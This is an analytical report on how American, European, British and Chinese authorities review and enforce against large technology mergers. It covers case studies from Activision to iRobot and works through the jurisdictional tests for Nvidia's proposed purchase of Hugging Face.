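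This uncertainty is riskier for companies where filing is compulsory. In Germany, if a hire turns out to be a merger that meets the thresholds, the buyer should have notified it and waited for clearance, and the Bundeskartellamt can fine it for not doing so. According to a University of Würzburg commentary, the Bundeskartellamt did not think it could review such hires until the Inflection case.

Uncertainty about what counts as a merger also weakens the EU's early warning system. The Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to report only deals that are mergers under EU law, so a company that regards its deal as recruitment has no reason to report it. Gatekeepers had reported 25 deals by March 2025, according to WilmerHale, and none of those reports had led the Commission to open an investigation. The Commission was already pursuing the Inflection deal before Microsoft reported it.

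Mundt would rather change the thresholds than introduce call-in powers, which he thinks leave companies unsure whether a deal is safe. According to the law firm Noerr, he has proposed lowering Germany's transaction value threshold from €400 million to €300 million, and reform of the requirement for substantial domestic operations is also under discussion. Companies had filed about 130 deals under the transaction value threshold since it was introduced. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, which was among those that withdrew their requests over Inflection, wants a call-in power.

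Changing the thresholds would help with a case like Inflection, where the authorities agreed that there was a merger but the deal lacked a link to their territory. It would help less with partnerships like Microsoft's with OpenAI, where influence grows over years and no single payment marks when it becomes important.

Even an authority with jurisdiction would find a hire hard to undo. It can order a company to sell a subsidiary or give up a licence, but it cannot order engineers to return to their old employer. To protect competition, it would therefore usually have to act before the staff moved, which can happen within days of the announcement.

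## From power to action: what the authorities have done with deals between American companies

Together, the American, European and British authorities can review most large deals between American technology companies, but they block very few. This is partly because the law requires them to prove harm, and partly because they pursue only the cases they think are worth their staff's time and the political trouble.

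### Who must review, and who may choose

The European Commission has the least choice, because it must issue a decision on every deal that companies have to notify to it. To save effort, it handles easy deals quickly under a simplified procedure, in which companies file a shorter form and officials write a brief decision. According to the Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026), 88% of decisions used this procedure.

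American agencies can let the waiting period run out without deciding anything, or end it early. They ended it early for Google's $32 billion purchase of the cloud-security company Wiz, even though a government shutdown had put early clearances on hold. The law firm Simpson Thacher thinks that decision had "political overtones". The *DAMITT 2025 Review*, by the law firm Dechert, counts only 16 significant merger investigations that the agencies concluded in 2025. Companies report more than 2,000 deals in a typical year.

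The CMA chooses its cases from deals that companies mostly don't have to report. *UK merger control* (O'Carroll, 2026), a presentation by the CMA's senior director for mergers, says that staff looked at 902 deals in the year to March 2026 and called in 14. Companies sent 217 briefing papers, up from 39 in 2017/18. The CMA also narrows cases after picking them. When the oilfield services company SLB bought its rival ChampionX, staff considered more than ten ways the deal might harm competition and dropped most of them before the formal investigation began.

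EU countries with call-in powers have as much freedom as the CMA but have hardly used it. Referrals to the Commission under Article 22 are also rare. Member states made 52 requests between 1990 and May 2025, and the Commission refused four, according to its merger statistics.

The CMA looks only at deals that already seem suspicious, so its investigations lead to action more often than the Commission's. In 2025/26, a quarter of its 32 first-phase decisions led to action, four by sending the deal to an in-depth inquiry and four by accepting remedies. The Commission approved 97% of its deals without conditions in 2025. This doesn't show that the CMA is stricter, because the Commission's total includes hundreds of deals that the CMA would never have investigated.

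### Ten technology deals since 2020

The table shows what happened to ten deals between American technology companies. A dash means that China's review played no visible part. These are among the best-known deals of the period, some of them because they ran into trouble, so the table doesn't show how an average deal fares.

| Deal, price and year agreed | US | EU | UK | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
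| Facebook and Giphy, $315m, 2020 | no challenge | no Commission review | ordered a sale | – | undone in 2023 |
| AMD and Xilinx, $35bn, 2020 | no challenge | cleared | cleared | conditions | closed in 2022 |
| Microsoft and Activision, $69bn, 2022 | FTC sued and lost | conditions | blocked, then cleared a changed deal | cleared | closed in 2023 |
| Broadcom and VMware, $61bn, 2022 | no challenge | conditions | cleared after in-depth inquiry | conditions | closed in 2023 |
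| Amazon and iRobot, $1.7bn, 2022 | investigated | objected | cleared | – | abandoned in 2024 |
| Adobe and Figma, $20bn, 2022 | investigated | objected | objected provisionally | – | abandoned in 2023 |
| Synopsys and Ansys, $35bn, 2024 | conditions | conditions | conditions | conditions | closed in 2025 |
| HPE and Juniper, $14bn, 2024 | sued, then settled | cleared | cleared | – | closed in 2025 |
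| AMD and ZT Systems, $4.9bn, 2024 | no challenge | no objection | no objection | – | closed in 2025 |
| Google and Wiz, $32bn, 2025 | cleared early | cleared | no investigation | – | closed in 2026 |

No authority was always the strictest. The Commission raised the objections that ended Amazon's purchase of iRobot, which the CMA had cleared. The CMA was the strictest on Activision and Giphy, and the Justice Department was the only one of the three to object to HPE's purchase of Juniper.

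### Microsoft and Activision

In January 2022 Microsoft agreed to buy Activision Blizzard, the publisher of *Call of Duty*. The authorities worried most about cloud gaming, in which players stream games that run on remote servers. Cloud gaming made up only about 1% of the market for distributing games in 2022, but Microsoft could have slowed its rivals' growth by keeping Activision's games for its own service. The European Commission was less worried about consoles. Europeans had bought four Sony PlayStations for every Microsoft Xbox, so Microsoft had good reason to keep selling games to PlayStation owners.

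The Commission cleared the deal in May 2023 after Microsoft offered free ten-year licences letting players in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) stream the Activision games they owned on any cloud service. The CMA had blocked the deal the month before because it thought Microsoft's promises to its rivals would leave Microsoft with too much control. Microsoft then changed the deal so that Ubisoft, a French games publisher, would buy the cloud rights outside the European Economic Area to everything Activision released over the next 15 years. The CMA cleared this version on 13 October 2023, as its *Microsoft concession a gamechanger that will promote competition* explains. Martin Coleman, who chaired the British panel, said there that the CMA, the Commission and the FTC agreed about the problem but differed over how to solve it.

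The FTC had sued in December 2022 to stop the deal altogether. A federal judge refused to halt it, and an appeals court upheld that ruling in May 2025, according to the FTC's *Order Granting Joint Motion to Change Hearing Date* (2025). The FTC, by then under Republican control, dropped its case two weeks later, Cheddar reports. The FTC obtained nothing, while the British agency obtained a structural change that applied in much of the world.

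### Amazon and iRobot

Amazon agreed in 2022 to buy iRobot, the Massachusetts company that makes Roomba robot vacuum cleaners. The Commission opened an in-depth investigation in July 2023 and sent Amazon its objections in November. iRobot's rivals sell their products on Amazon's marketplace, and the Commission thought Amazon could remove them, show them less prominently, deny them labels such as "Amazon's Choice" or charge them more to advertise. It also thought Amazon would profit from doing so, according to Fortune (2024). The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the Commission had dropped a second concern, that data from iRobot's users would strengthen Amazon's marketplace.

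DW's *Amazon abandons iRobot buyout after EU objections* reports that the CMA had cleared the iRobot deal in June 2023. Evans (2024), an academic commentary, points out that the CMA, like the Commission, thought Amazon could shut rivals out. But the CMA did not expect Amazon to gain from doing so in the UK, where sales of robot vacuums were modest. The Commission was looking mainly at France, Germany, Italy and Spain, where Amazon's marketplace was a particularly important sales channel for robot vacuums.

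On 29 January 2024 Amazon and iRobot abandoned their deal, saying there was "no path to regulatory approval in the European Union" (Confino, 2024, in *Amazon's failed iRobot deal is European regulators' latest win*). The European Commission never issued a final decision, and no court tested its reasoning. The FTC, which had also been investigating, welcomed the outcome.

### Synopsys and Ansys

Synopsys sells software for designing chips, and Ansys sells software that simulates how products behave. They announced a $35 billion merger in January 2024. Their products mostly complemented each other, and the authorities found the clearest problems in three small areas where the companies competed: software for designing optical devices, software for photonic devices (which process light), and tools that estimate a chip's power consumption early in its design.

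Almost everywhere, the remedy was for Synopsys to sell its optical and photonic tools and for Ansys to sell its power-analysis tool. The Commission accepted this in January 2025, the CMA in March and the FTC in May, all without a full in-depth inquiry or a trial. Selling a whole product line suits several authorities at once, because a buyer that takes over the business worldwide competes in every country. Microsoft's licences for cloud games in Europe, by contrast, did not help players in Britain.

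### HPE and Juniper

HPE and Juniper both sell the equipment and software that run wireless networks in offices, hospitals and universities. The European Commission cleared HPE's purchase of Juniper unconditionally in August 2024, and the CMA cleared it too. The US Justice Department sued to block it in January 2025. It said the companies were the second- and third-largest suppliers of such networks to large American customers, and that the merged company and the market leader, Cisco, would together have more than 70% of sales. Geography can explain much of this difference, since two companies may be close rivals in one country and face more competitors in another.

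The department settled in June 2025, days before the trial. HPE agreed to sell a line of networking products for smaller businesses and to license the source code of some of Juniper's AI software for managing networks. Critics doubted that these terms resolved the complaint, because the lawsuit was about large customers. Two senior officials in the Antitrust Division lost their jobs the following month. One of them, Roger Alford, then publicly accused the department's leadership of letting well-connected lobbyists influence the settlement.

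### China's part

Chinese approval matters most in chip deals, because the large American chip companies sell so much in China that they usually must file there and wait for clearance. China's merger law also lets the regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, consider a deal's effect on the national economy, so it can ask for promises that have little to do with competition in the European or American sense.

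China's antitrust regulator often asks for continued supply. AMD, which makes processors, had to promise to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms when it bought Xilinx, which makes chips that customers can reprogram. Broadcom had to make promises about compatibility with rival hardware when it bought VMware, whose software lets one server do the work of many. China approved the merger of Synopsys and Ansys in July 2025 on several conditions, including that they honour existing contracts with Chinese customers. The approval came less than two weeks after the US government lifted a short-lived restriction on sales of chip-design software to China, and the deal closed three days after the approval.

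China can also stop a deal by not deciding. In 2023 Intel abandoned its purchase of the Israeli chip maker Tower because China had not approved it by the contract's deadline. China may also investigate a buyer after approving a deal. In September 2025 the Chinese authority said Nvidia had broken conditions attached to its purchase of Mellanox, which the authority had cleared five years earlier. Two months later the White House said China had agreed to end its antitrust investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade truce. An American buyer therefore has to consider relations between the two governments as well as market shares.

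### How often authorities block deals

Companies notified the European Commission of 9,647 deals between September 1990 and May 2025. The Commission prohibited 33, or about one in 300, and approved another 512 after the companies offered commitments. Since the start of 2020 it has prohibited only three, including Illumina's purchase of Grail, a decision it later had to withdraw. It prohibited none in 2025.

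The British figures are similar. This table uses the CMA's *Annual merger investigation outcomes*.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deals considered | 848 | 1,037 | 881 |
| First-phase investigations | 56 | 38 | 39 |
| In-depth inquiries | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| – cleared unconditionally | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| – cleared with remedies | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| – blocked | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| – abandoned | 2 | 1 | 0 |

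A company faces very little risk when the CMA merely considers its deal, but much more once the CMA opens an in-depth inquiry. Of the 197 in-depth inquiries that ended between April 2005 and March 2026, 21 ended in prohibition and 44 in abandonment or cancellation, a third in total, according to O'Carroll's figures. At the Commission, 89 of about 300 in-depth cases ended without approval, including 56 that the companies withdrew during that phase. Lawyers therefore work hard to settle a case in the first phase.

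The United States also had fewer confrontations in 2025. Dechert counted eight cases settled before a lawsuit, the most since 2022, and one abandoned deal, down from a record nine in 2024.

### What the counts miss

A count of prohibitions leaves out deals that the companies dropped. Between January 2020 and May 2025, companies withdrew 12 deals during the Commission's in-depth reviews, four times the number it prohibited. The 12 included Amazon's planned purchase of iRobot and Adobe's planned purchase of Figma. Withdrawals are still a rough measure of the Commission's influence, because companies also abandon deals when markets fall or a buyer changes its mind.

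Companies may also change a deal before anyone objects. Boeing's supplier Spirit AeroSystems also made parts for Airbus, Boeing's main rival. When Boeing bought Spirit, the companies arranged from the start for Airbus to buy most of the operations it depended on. That left the CMA with little to fix, so the deal counts as an unconditional clearance in the UK statistics, just like a deal that never raised concerns.

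Nobody can count the deals that companies never attempted. A company may drop a purchase because its lawyer says the European Commission would fight it, and no authority hears of it. Strict enforcement can therefore prevent harmful deals without a single case, but it can also discourage harmless ones. A fall in the number of prohibitions might mean that an authority has become more lenient or that companies have become more careful.

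In the UK, leniency looks like the better explanation. *UK Mergers* (2026), by the consultancy Compass Lexecon, counted eight deals in 2025 that the CMA either cleared only with remedies or examined in depth. That was the lowest number in 20 years, and Compass Lexecon found no matching fall in merger activity. It says this is because the CMA now decides, after reading a briefing paper, not to call in some deals that it would have called in before.

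The denominator, the Commission's 9,647 notifications, is misleading too. It includes thousands of deals that could not have harmed anyone, such as investment funds buying office buildings, and leaves out nearly every purchase of a small AI company because the company's sales are too low to require notification. The rate of one in 300 is therefore a poor guide to how an authority would treat a dominant chip maker buying a start-up.

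### The CMA's change of course

The CMA was among the world's most active merger authorities for several years. Dubowitz and Pritchard (2026), in *Merger outcomes before and after the ‘CMA reset’*, studied 344 significant outcomes since 2003 and dated the rise in its activity to 2018, when the CMA began to worry that it had let too many digital mergers through. Brexit, which let the CMA review deals that previously went only to the European Commission, contributed less. According to Compass Lexecon, more than two in five significant cases between 2018 and 2023 ended with the deal not going ahead, compared with fewer than one in four before. The share involving only foreign companies rose from one in nine to one in three.

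Ministers then decided that this was deterring investment in the country. In November 2024, weeks after Prime Minister Keir Starmer criticised the regulators, the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, announced a review of how the authority handles remedies, according to Axios' *U.K. set to join global retreat from trust-busting* (2024). The government replaced the CMA's chair in January 2025 and later gave the authority a "strategic steer", a formal statement of priorities, which asked it to support economic growth. The law firm HSF Kramer describes the changes to the merger guidance as a response to the steer.

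Under its revised guidance, the CMA may "wait and see" what other authorities do before it decides whether to open a case. According to the law firm Baker Botts, this applies to deals that concern only markets wider than the UK and that might otherwise have reached an in-depth inquiry. The CMA looks at whether remedies companies agree to elsewhere would also solve the problem in the UK. Weil says the purpose is to avoid duplicate reviews.

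Relying on another authority's remedy saves everyone work if the remedy is worldwide, as it was for Synopsys and Ansys, but works badly if it covers only one jurisdiction, as the Commission's cloud gaming licences did. It also requires another authority to be reviewing the deal. Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection fell below the EU thresholds and required no ordinary filing in the United States, so there would have been no foreign remedy for the CMA to rely on. The CMA's four-month limit for closed deals can also run out while it waits.

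The policy has had little direct effect so far, since the CMA used it only twice in 2025/26. The law firm Cooley (2026) expects the retreat from global deals to continue. But Compass Lexecon sees "no dramatic retreat from the world stage" yet, because investigations of British companies have also fallen.

The CMA still acts when it sees a particular problem in the UK. It required SLB to sell its British business in chemicals for oil production before buying ChampionX. Because rivals needed ChampionX's drilling parts and sensors, the CMA also required the sale of one worldwide business and the worldwide licensing of another product. In 2025 it sent the merger of Getty Images and Shutterstock, two American suppliers of stock photographs, to an in-depth inquiry after the US Justice Department had cleared it without conditions. That inquiry was still open in March 2026.

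People disagree about how much of the change the government caused. The CMA conditionally approved 12 deals in 2023, seven in 2024 and six in 2025. Antonio Bavasso of Simpson Thacher told the Financial Times that the figures reflect government pressure, according to PYMNTS. The CMA replied that its numbers depend on which deals companies propose. The sharpest fall came in 2024, before the government removed the chair, so pressure from ministers cannot be the whole explanation. Lawyers such as Bavasso and Pritchard advise merging companies, so they have an interest in the view that the old CMA was too strict.

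The CMA has also become more open to promises about future conduct. Its December 2025 guidance says such remedies can work in some cases, though selling a business is generally more reliable. Microsoft's offer of cloud-gaming licences might have a better chance of being accepted today than it did in 2023.

### Staff, proof and American pressure

The CMA's in-depth inquiries took 6.3 months on average in 2025/26, not counting the first phase and the talks before it. Dechert found that significant American investigations in 2025 took an average of 12.3 months from the deal's announcement to the end of the investigation. An authority can run only a limited number of these at once, and each one ties up economists and lawyers who could be working on cartels or abuse of dominance.

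Vertical cases are also hard to prove, because the authority has to show what the merged company would probably do. The Commission had this difficulty in court over General Electric's proposed purchase of Honeywell. The buyer can also weaken the case during the review. Microsoft signed contracts to supply Activision's games to Nintendo and several cloud-gaming companies, and the American judge relied on them when she refused to halt the deal.

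The Trump administration has made it politically riskier for foreign authorities to block American deals. In February 2025 the president signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs against countries whose taxes, fines or regulations discriminate against American companies. After the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for abusing its position in online advertising, he threatened a trade investigation, and in December the US trade representative named European companies that might face restrictions in return. These threats concerned digital taxes, platform rules and fines, not mergers. But prohibiting a large American deal would give Washington an obvious new grievance, as the Commission nearly did over Boeing in 1997.

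It is hard to tell whether such threats have changed any merger decision. The number of in-depth investigations the Commission opened was already falling before Trump returned to office, from eight in 2022 to three in 2024, and it opened none in the first five months of 2025. It also fined Google despite the memorandum. UK officials speak more openly about international politics. Cardell listed "prioritising UK interests where global and domestic regimes intersect" among the CMA's objectives, according to Clifford Chance's *Chatham House Competition Policy 2025* (2026).

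### Too lenient or too strict?

Civil society groups think the Commission has been too lenient with AI companies, and their main example is Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, said in *Refusal to probe AI merger threatens fair competition* that it "deeply regrets" the unconditional clearance. It and several partners had asked the Commission for an in-depth investigation. They argued that Run:ai's software would add another barrier protecting Nvidia's chips from competition, and that Europe already depended too much on those chips, which most of its large computing clusters used.

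The Commission had asked only whether the purchase would help Nvidia shut out rivals, and Run:ai's competitors had reassured it. ARTICLE 19 does not answer their evidence in its statement. It is concerned about the total power Nvidia has built up, to which Run:ai added a little. A regulator that reviews one deal at a time can approve each small addition and still allow a large total. The Commission's draft merger guidelines try to address this by considering whether a purchase entrenches a dominant company. Dependence on a single foreign supplier is a different objection, which merger law covers only as far as it affects competition.

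The opposite complaint is that European authorities stop American deals that American authorities would allow. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the CMA's decision on Activision the company's darkest day in four decades in Britain. Simpson Thacher writes that the CMA used to aspire to be the world's "antitrust enforcer of last resort", until ministers pushed it back towards domestic mergers. These critics' strongest evidence is what happened to iRobot.

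After Amazon withdrew, iRobot cut 31% of its staff and its chief executive left. In December 2025 it filed for bankruptcy with about $190 million in debt. A court approved its sale to Picea, the Chinese company that made most of its vacuum cleaners, according to Inside Retail's *Judge clears bankrupt IRobot’s sale to Chinese manufacturer*. iRobot left bankruptcy in January 2026 as a private company. *Blocked, Bankrupt, and Bought Abroad*, an article in the University of Miami Law Review, calls the Amazon deal the company's intended lifeline. On this view, the Commission's attempt to protect competition removed one of the market's best-known competitors and led to its sale to a Chinese owner.

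iRobot was already in decline when Amazon offered $1.7 billion for it in 2022. Fortune (2025) reports that its earnings had been falling since 2021, when the market valued it at $3.56 billion, because of cheaper Chinese rivals and supply problems after the pandemic. In 2025, a 46% American tariff on goods from Vietnam, where Picea made most Roombas, cost it another $23 million. Amazon might still have saved iRobot, since it could have covered the losses for years.

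But the Commission was concerned that Amazon would push iRobot's rivals off its marketplace, not that iRobot would disappear. Those rivals were taking iRobot's customers, which shows that the market remained competitive without the deal, but not what Amazon would have done if it had owned iRobot.

An authority can take a target's weakness into account if there is enough evidence of it. In 2025/26, after an in-depth inquiry, the CMA cleared Constellation's purchase of Aston Barclay, a smaller rival in British car auctions, because Aston Barclay would probably have left the market anyway and no buyer that raised fewer concerns wanted the whole business. That reasoning is harder to apply to a company like iRobot in 2023, which was losing money but still had a leading brand and was nearly two years from bankruptcy.

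## Running the Nvidia and Hugging Face deal through every test

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, and it expects the purchase to close in the first half of 2027. The deal had not yet received clearance in early December. The published figures are enough to settle some of the jurisdictional tests, but others depend on facts that only the companies know.

### What Nvidia is buying

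Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish and download AI models. According to NVIDIA, more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use it, and it holds more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and a million applications. Most users pay nothing, and the company earns money mainly from paid accounts and renting out computing power. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts Hugging Face's annualised revenue at $150 million. The company also maintains Transformers, a free software library for loading and running models.

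Both companies are American. Nvidia is a Delaware corporation with headquarters in California, according to NVIDIA's *Form 10-K* (2026), and Fortune's *It's official* (2026) describes Hugging Face as a New York start-up. Hugging Face has French founders and a Paris office, which may make French politicians more interested in the deal but doesn't by itself bring the deal under French merger rules.

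The price is nearly twice what Nvidia paid for Mellanox, previously its largest acquisition, and almost three times Hugging Face's 2023 valuation of $4.5 billion. About $11.9 billion goes to shareholders, and up to $1 billion is stock meant to retain employees, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's securities filing.

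Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that developers would choose their own models, clouds and chips, and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use the platform.

### The results of the tests

Nvidia is buying the whole company, so the deal counts as a merger under every system. Jurisdiction therefore depends on whether the deal has enough connection with each territory. The table applies each test to the publicly available figures.

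| Test | Result | Confidence | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| US filing | required | certain | – |
| EU main test | not met | certain | – |
| EU alternative test | not met | likely | audited EU turnover |
| French turnover test | not met | likely | French turnover |
| German tests | filing required | likely | German turnover and users |
| Austrian price test | open | unknown | Austrian users |
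| Italian call-in | size condition met | certain | whether the authority sees a concrete risk |
| Referral to the Commission | possible | unknown | whether a member state will ask |
| UK turnover test | not met | likely | UK turnover |
| UK share of supply test | open | unknown | UK shares in a category both supply |
| UK hybrid test | met | likely | Nvidia's UK turnover |

In the United States, both companies must file and wait before closing, because the price is far above $535.5 million, the threshold above which deals must be reported regardless of the companies' size. The filing fee is $2.46 million.

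*Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026) gives the price as roughly €11.13 billion, which implies an exchange rate of about $1.16 to the euro. At that rate, Hugging Face's annualised revenue is about €129 million. The main EU test requires more than €250 million of turnover in the EU alone, so Hugging Face would fail it even if all its customers were in the EU.

The alternative test requires the target to have EU turnover of more than €100 million, including more than €25 million in each of three member states. The €100 million would be 77% of Hugging Face's annualised revenue, which is improbable for a New York company with users all over the world. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year, whereas the Commission starts from the last audited accounts. If audited revenue was 23% lower than the annualised figure, Hugging Face's worldwide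 turnover was below €100 million and it could not have met the test.

### France, Germany and the call-in states

France's ordinary test has long required at least two of the companies to have French turnover above €50 million each. A reform that French lawmakers took up in 2024 raises the figure to €80 million. Hugging Face would need to earn 39% of its revenue in France to meet even the lower figure. France therefore probably cannot review the deal under this test, even though it has closer ties to Hugging Face than any other European country.

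Germany can probably review the deal. If Hugging Face has more than €17.5 million of revenue in Germany, about 14% of its total, the deal meets Germany's ordinary test, assuming Nvidia sells more than €50 million there. If Hugging Face's German revenue is lower, the price test applies, and the price is almost 28 times the €400 million minimum. The companies would then have to file only if Hugging Face has substantial operations in Germany.

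Inflection's chatbot had too few German users to pass that test. The case for Hugging Face is stronger, because developers use it to build other products and most of them don't pay, so its turnover understates its importance. If 3% of its 18 million accounts were in Germany, that would be 540,000 accounts, though the German authority would also want to know how many of the 18 million are active. Nvidia could reply that the relevant activity is the paid services, and that their turnover is a fair measure of their position.

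Austria's test works the same way, and the price is more than 50 times the Austrian minimum. But Hugging Face's user base there may be too small to count as substantial, since Austria has about a ninth of Germany's population.

Italy's call-in power requires €5 billion of worldwide turnover, regardless of the target's sales. Nvidia alone far exceeds that, since NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $68.1 billion for a single quarter. The Italian authority still has to see a concrete risk to competition in Italy, as it did with Run:ai. It can call in a deal until six months after closing, so if this one closes on 30 June 2027, the authority can act until the end of December. In Denmark and Sweden, Nvidia's own sales might be enough to meet the turnover condition.

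Any of these countries could refer the deal to the European Commission. If Nvidia wins its pending court case over Run:ai, a referral from Germany or Austria under that country's ordinary rules would still be valid, but one from Italy might not be. Luxembourg could also refer the deal as long as it has no merger law of its own.

If at least three EU member states could review the deal, Nvidia could ask the European Commission for a single review instead. That would be simpler than separate reviews in Germany, Austria and Italy, but the Commission also has the most staff to examine Nvidia.

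### The United Kingdom

Hugging Face almost certainly fails the UK's turnover test, because £100 million is most of its worldwide revenue.

The share of supply test requires both companies to supply the same kind of product or service. Nvidia has its own online catalogue of AI models and software, called NGC, so the CMA could define a category such as platforms for downloading AI models and count downloads by British users. Hugging Face alone may well have more than a quarter of such a category, in which case any addition from Nvidia would meet the test. No public figures show the British shares.

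The hybrid test is easier for the CMA to meet. Nvidia's share of the world market for GPUs is above 80% by one estimate, so it very probably supplies a third of some category of chips in the UK. Hugging Face supplies British developers, and it doesn't matter that many of them pay nothing. It is less certain that Nvidia's UK turnover exceeds the required £350 million. That threshold is less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to January 2026, but Nvidia sells many chips to manufacturers in Asia that build them into servers, so a chip that ends up in a British data centre may count as a sale in Taiwan. Even so, Nvidia would fall short only if it sold very little directly to British customers.

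Even if the CMA has jurisdiction, it can choose not to investigate. The platform is the same everywhere, so the CMA might wait to see whether American or European authorities obtain a remedy that also protects British developers. If the deal closed on 30 June 2027, the CMA would normally have until the end of October to start an in-depth inquiry.

China could also review the deal. Its ordinary test requires at least two of the companies to have Chinese sales above 800 million yuan each. Hugging Face would need to make about three-quarters of its revenue in China to reach that threshold, so the deal almost certainly fails the test. But the Chinese authority can demand a filing for deals below its thresholds, and it might do so here because Chinese laboratories release some of the leading open models.

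### What the authorities have done so far

The only step that press reports have confirmed is a US Justice Department inquiry. On 28 October 2026 Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the department was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to Stan. Officials also asked whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to hurt its rivals. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the particular questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

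Such questions are a normal part of a review and don't show that the department opposes the deal. Stan doesn't mention a second request. The department declined to comment on the inquiry but said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", using the White House's term for AI. That could mean keeping the industry competitive or not interfering with its largest American company.

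Hess (2026) notes in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* that the merger review is separate from an older inquiry into Nvidia's conduct. The older inquiry covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and whether it pressured buyers of its chips. France has its own conduct inquiry into Nvidia, which is also separate from the merger review. Evidence from these inquiries could help officials understand how Nvidia treats customers who also buy from rivals.

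In Europe, press reports up to early December described no merger filing with the Commission and no referral. Euronews' *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?* (2026), published four days after the announcement, predicted that the deal would likely draw significant EU concern because of its size and its implications for the bloc's digital independence. Neither ground gives the Commission jurisdiction, because a deal's size counts only through turnover and merger law has no sovereignty test.

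Nvidia told investors in a securities filing that the deal depends on regulatory approvals. That is not a merger filing, and almost every large acquisition carries the same condition. Nvidia may already be in contact with European regulators without any public news of it, because talks with the Commission and briefing papers to the CMA normally stay private.

Nvidia's timetable allows four to ten months between signing and closing. Significant American investigations in 2025 took an average of 12.3 months from a deal's announcement, by Dechert's count, and one of that length would end in September 2027. A referral to the Commission could also take longer than the timetable allows. If a member state made a request in early January 2027 and the Commission went on to an in-depth review, it would decide in about August under the ordinary time limits, not counting any talks before the filing.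 Nvidia's schedule is therefore realistic only if no authority examines the deal in depth.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the deal was still on course, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

### How owning the platform could hurt rivals

Hugging Face matters to competition in chips because it helps maintain the software that runs models on them. A model's files are the same whatever chip a developer uses, but software has to turn the model's calculations into instructions for a particular chip. When a laboratory releases a model with a new design, someone has to adapt that software and test it on each chipmaker's hardware. Hugging Face does part of this work through Transformers and related libraries.

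If Hugging Face's engineers always had new models working on Nvidia's chips within a day, but on AMD's chips only three months later, a developer who wanted the newest model would buy or rent Nvidia chips, even though Hugging Face had not banned any chipmaker. AMD could write the missing code itself because the library is open source. But Hugging Face's staff decide which changes go into the official version, so AMD would still depend on them to review its work promptly.

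Default settings could have a similar effect. Customers who rent computing power through the platform choose hardware from a menu, and many accept the preselected option. Huang promised that nobody would be required to use Nvidia hardware, but Nvidia could keep that promise and still make its own chips the default. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) identifies this kind of steering as the thing to watch.

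Hugging Face also influences which models developers notice. In September 2026 Qwen3.8-27B, a Chinese model, reached the top of the site's most-liked list after about 13,000 likes in a month, according to EconoTimes. That is few for a site with 18 million users, so a modest change in how it counts or displays likes could put a different model first. Nvidia has an interest in the ranking because it has published more than 500 models on the site. Stan reports that it has also held talks about taking over or investing more in Reflection AI, which makes open models. A biased ranking would harm rival model developers rather than chip makers.

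The deal could also give Nvidia sensitive information about other companies. Hugging Face can see which models companies download and what hardware they rent through the site. A rival chip maker that wants its next product to work on launch day may have to tell Hugging Face's engineers about it months earlier. If Nvidia's chip designers or sales staff could see that information, rivals would have to choose between sharing secrets with their main competitor and launching with worse support.

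Nvidia would lose little money by degrading the platform, because in the quarter to January 2026 it took in Hugging Face's annual revenue about every five hours. But it is paying $12.93 billion for the platform's users, so the more plausible danger is favouritism too slight to drive them away.

It is also unclear how many chip sales the platform can influence. The largest cloud companies and AI laboratories test chips before ordering them in huge quantities, so a default setting on a website won't change what they buy. Smaller companies and researchers are easier to steer, though many rent chips rather than buy them. An authority would need figures on how customers choose their hardware to show that favouritism would be profitable and that rivals would lose enough sales to harm competition.

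The Commission cleared the Run:ai deal partly because Run:ai lacked a significant position in its own market. Nvidia could not easily argue the same about Hugging Face, which is more like Arm, the chip designer whose technology most of the industry licenses. Nvidia gave up trying to buy Arm in 2022 after authorities objected. But Arm's customers needed its permission to use its designs, whereas anyone may copy most of the models on Hugging Face.

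### Can developers simply leave?

The best defence of the deal is that users would leave Hugging Face if it began to favour Nvidia, destroying the value of what Nvidia had bought. Most open models come with licences that let anyone host them elsewhere. Developers could download a model once and keep it on their own servers, and rivals such as AMD or Google could pay for a competing site.

Some evidence for this comes from China, where developers have been largely unable to reach Hugging Face since 2023. They use copies of the site and ModelScope, a similar platform run by Alibaba. This shows that another platform can attract many developers and models, but it is weaker evidence that users would leave voluntarily, because Chinese developers had no choice.

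The European Commission accepted a similar defence in 2018, when Microsoft bought GitHub, which programmers use to share code. It cleared the purchase without conditions because it thought developers would switch to other services if Microsoft made GitHub less open, so Microsoft would gain nothing by doing so. Nvidia's lawyers will probably rely on this case. But Nvidia has a far stronger position in chips than Microsoft had in the tools and cloud services it might have promoted through GitHub, which weakens the comparison.

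The models are also the easiest part of the platform to move. A company that leaves must check and change its software, because many programs fetch models from Hugging Face by name. It also leaves behind the discussions, download histories and reputations that help people choose among 3 million models. One developer can leave in an afternoon, but the move makes sense only if other people also start publishing elsewhere. Slight favouritism, such as a few weeks' delay in supporting a rival chip, might never push enough people to leave at once. The Commission would have to ask developers and model makers whether they would switch, much as it asked Run:ai's competitors about compatibility.

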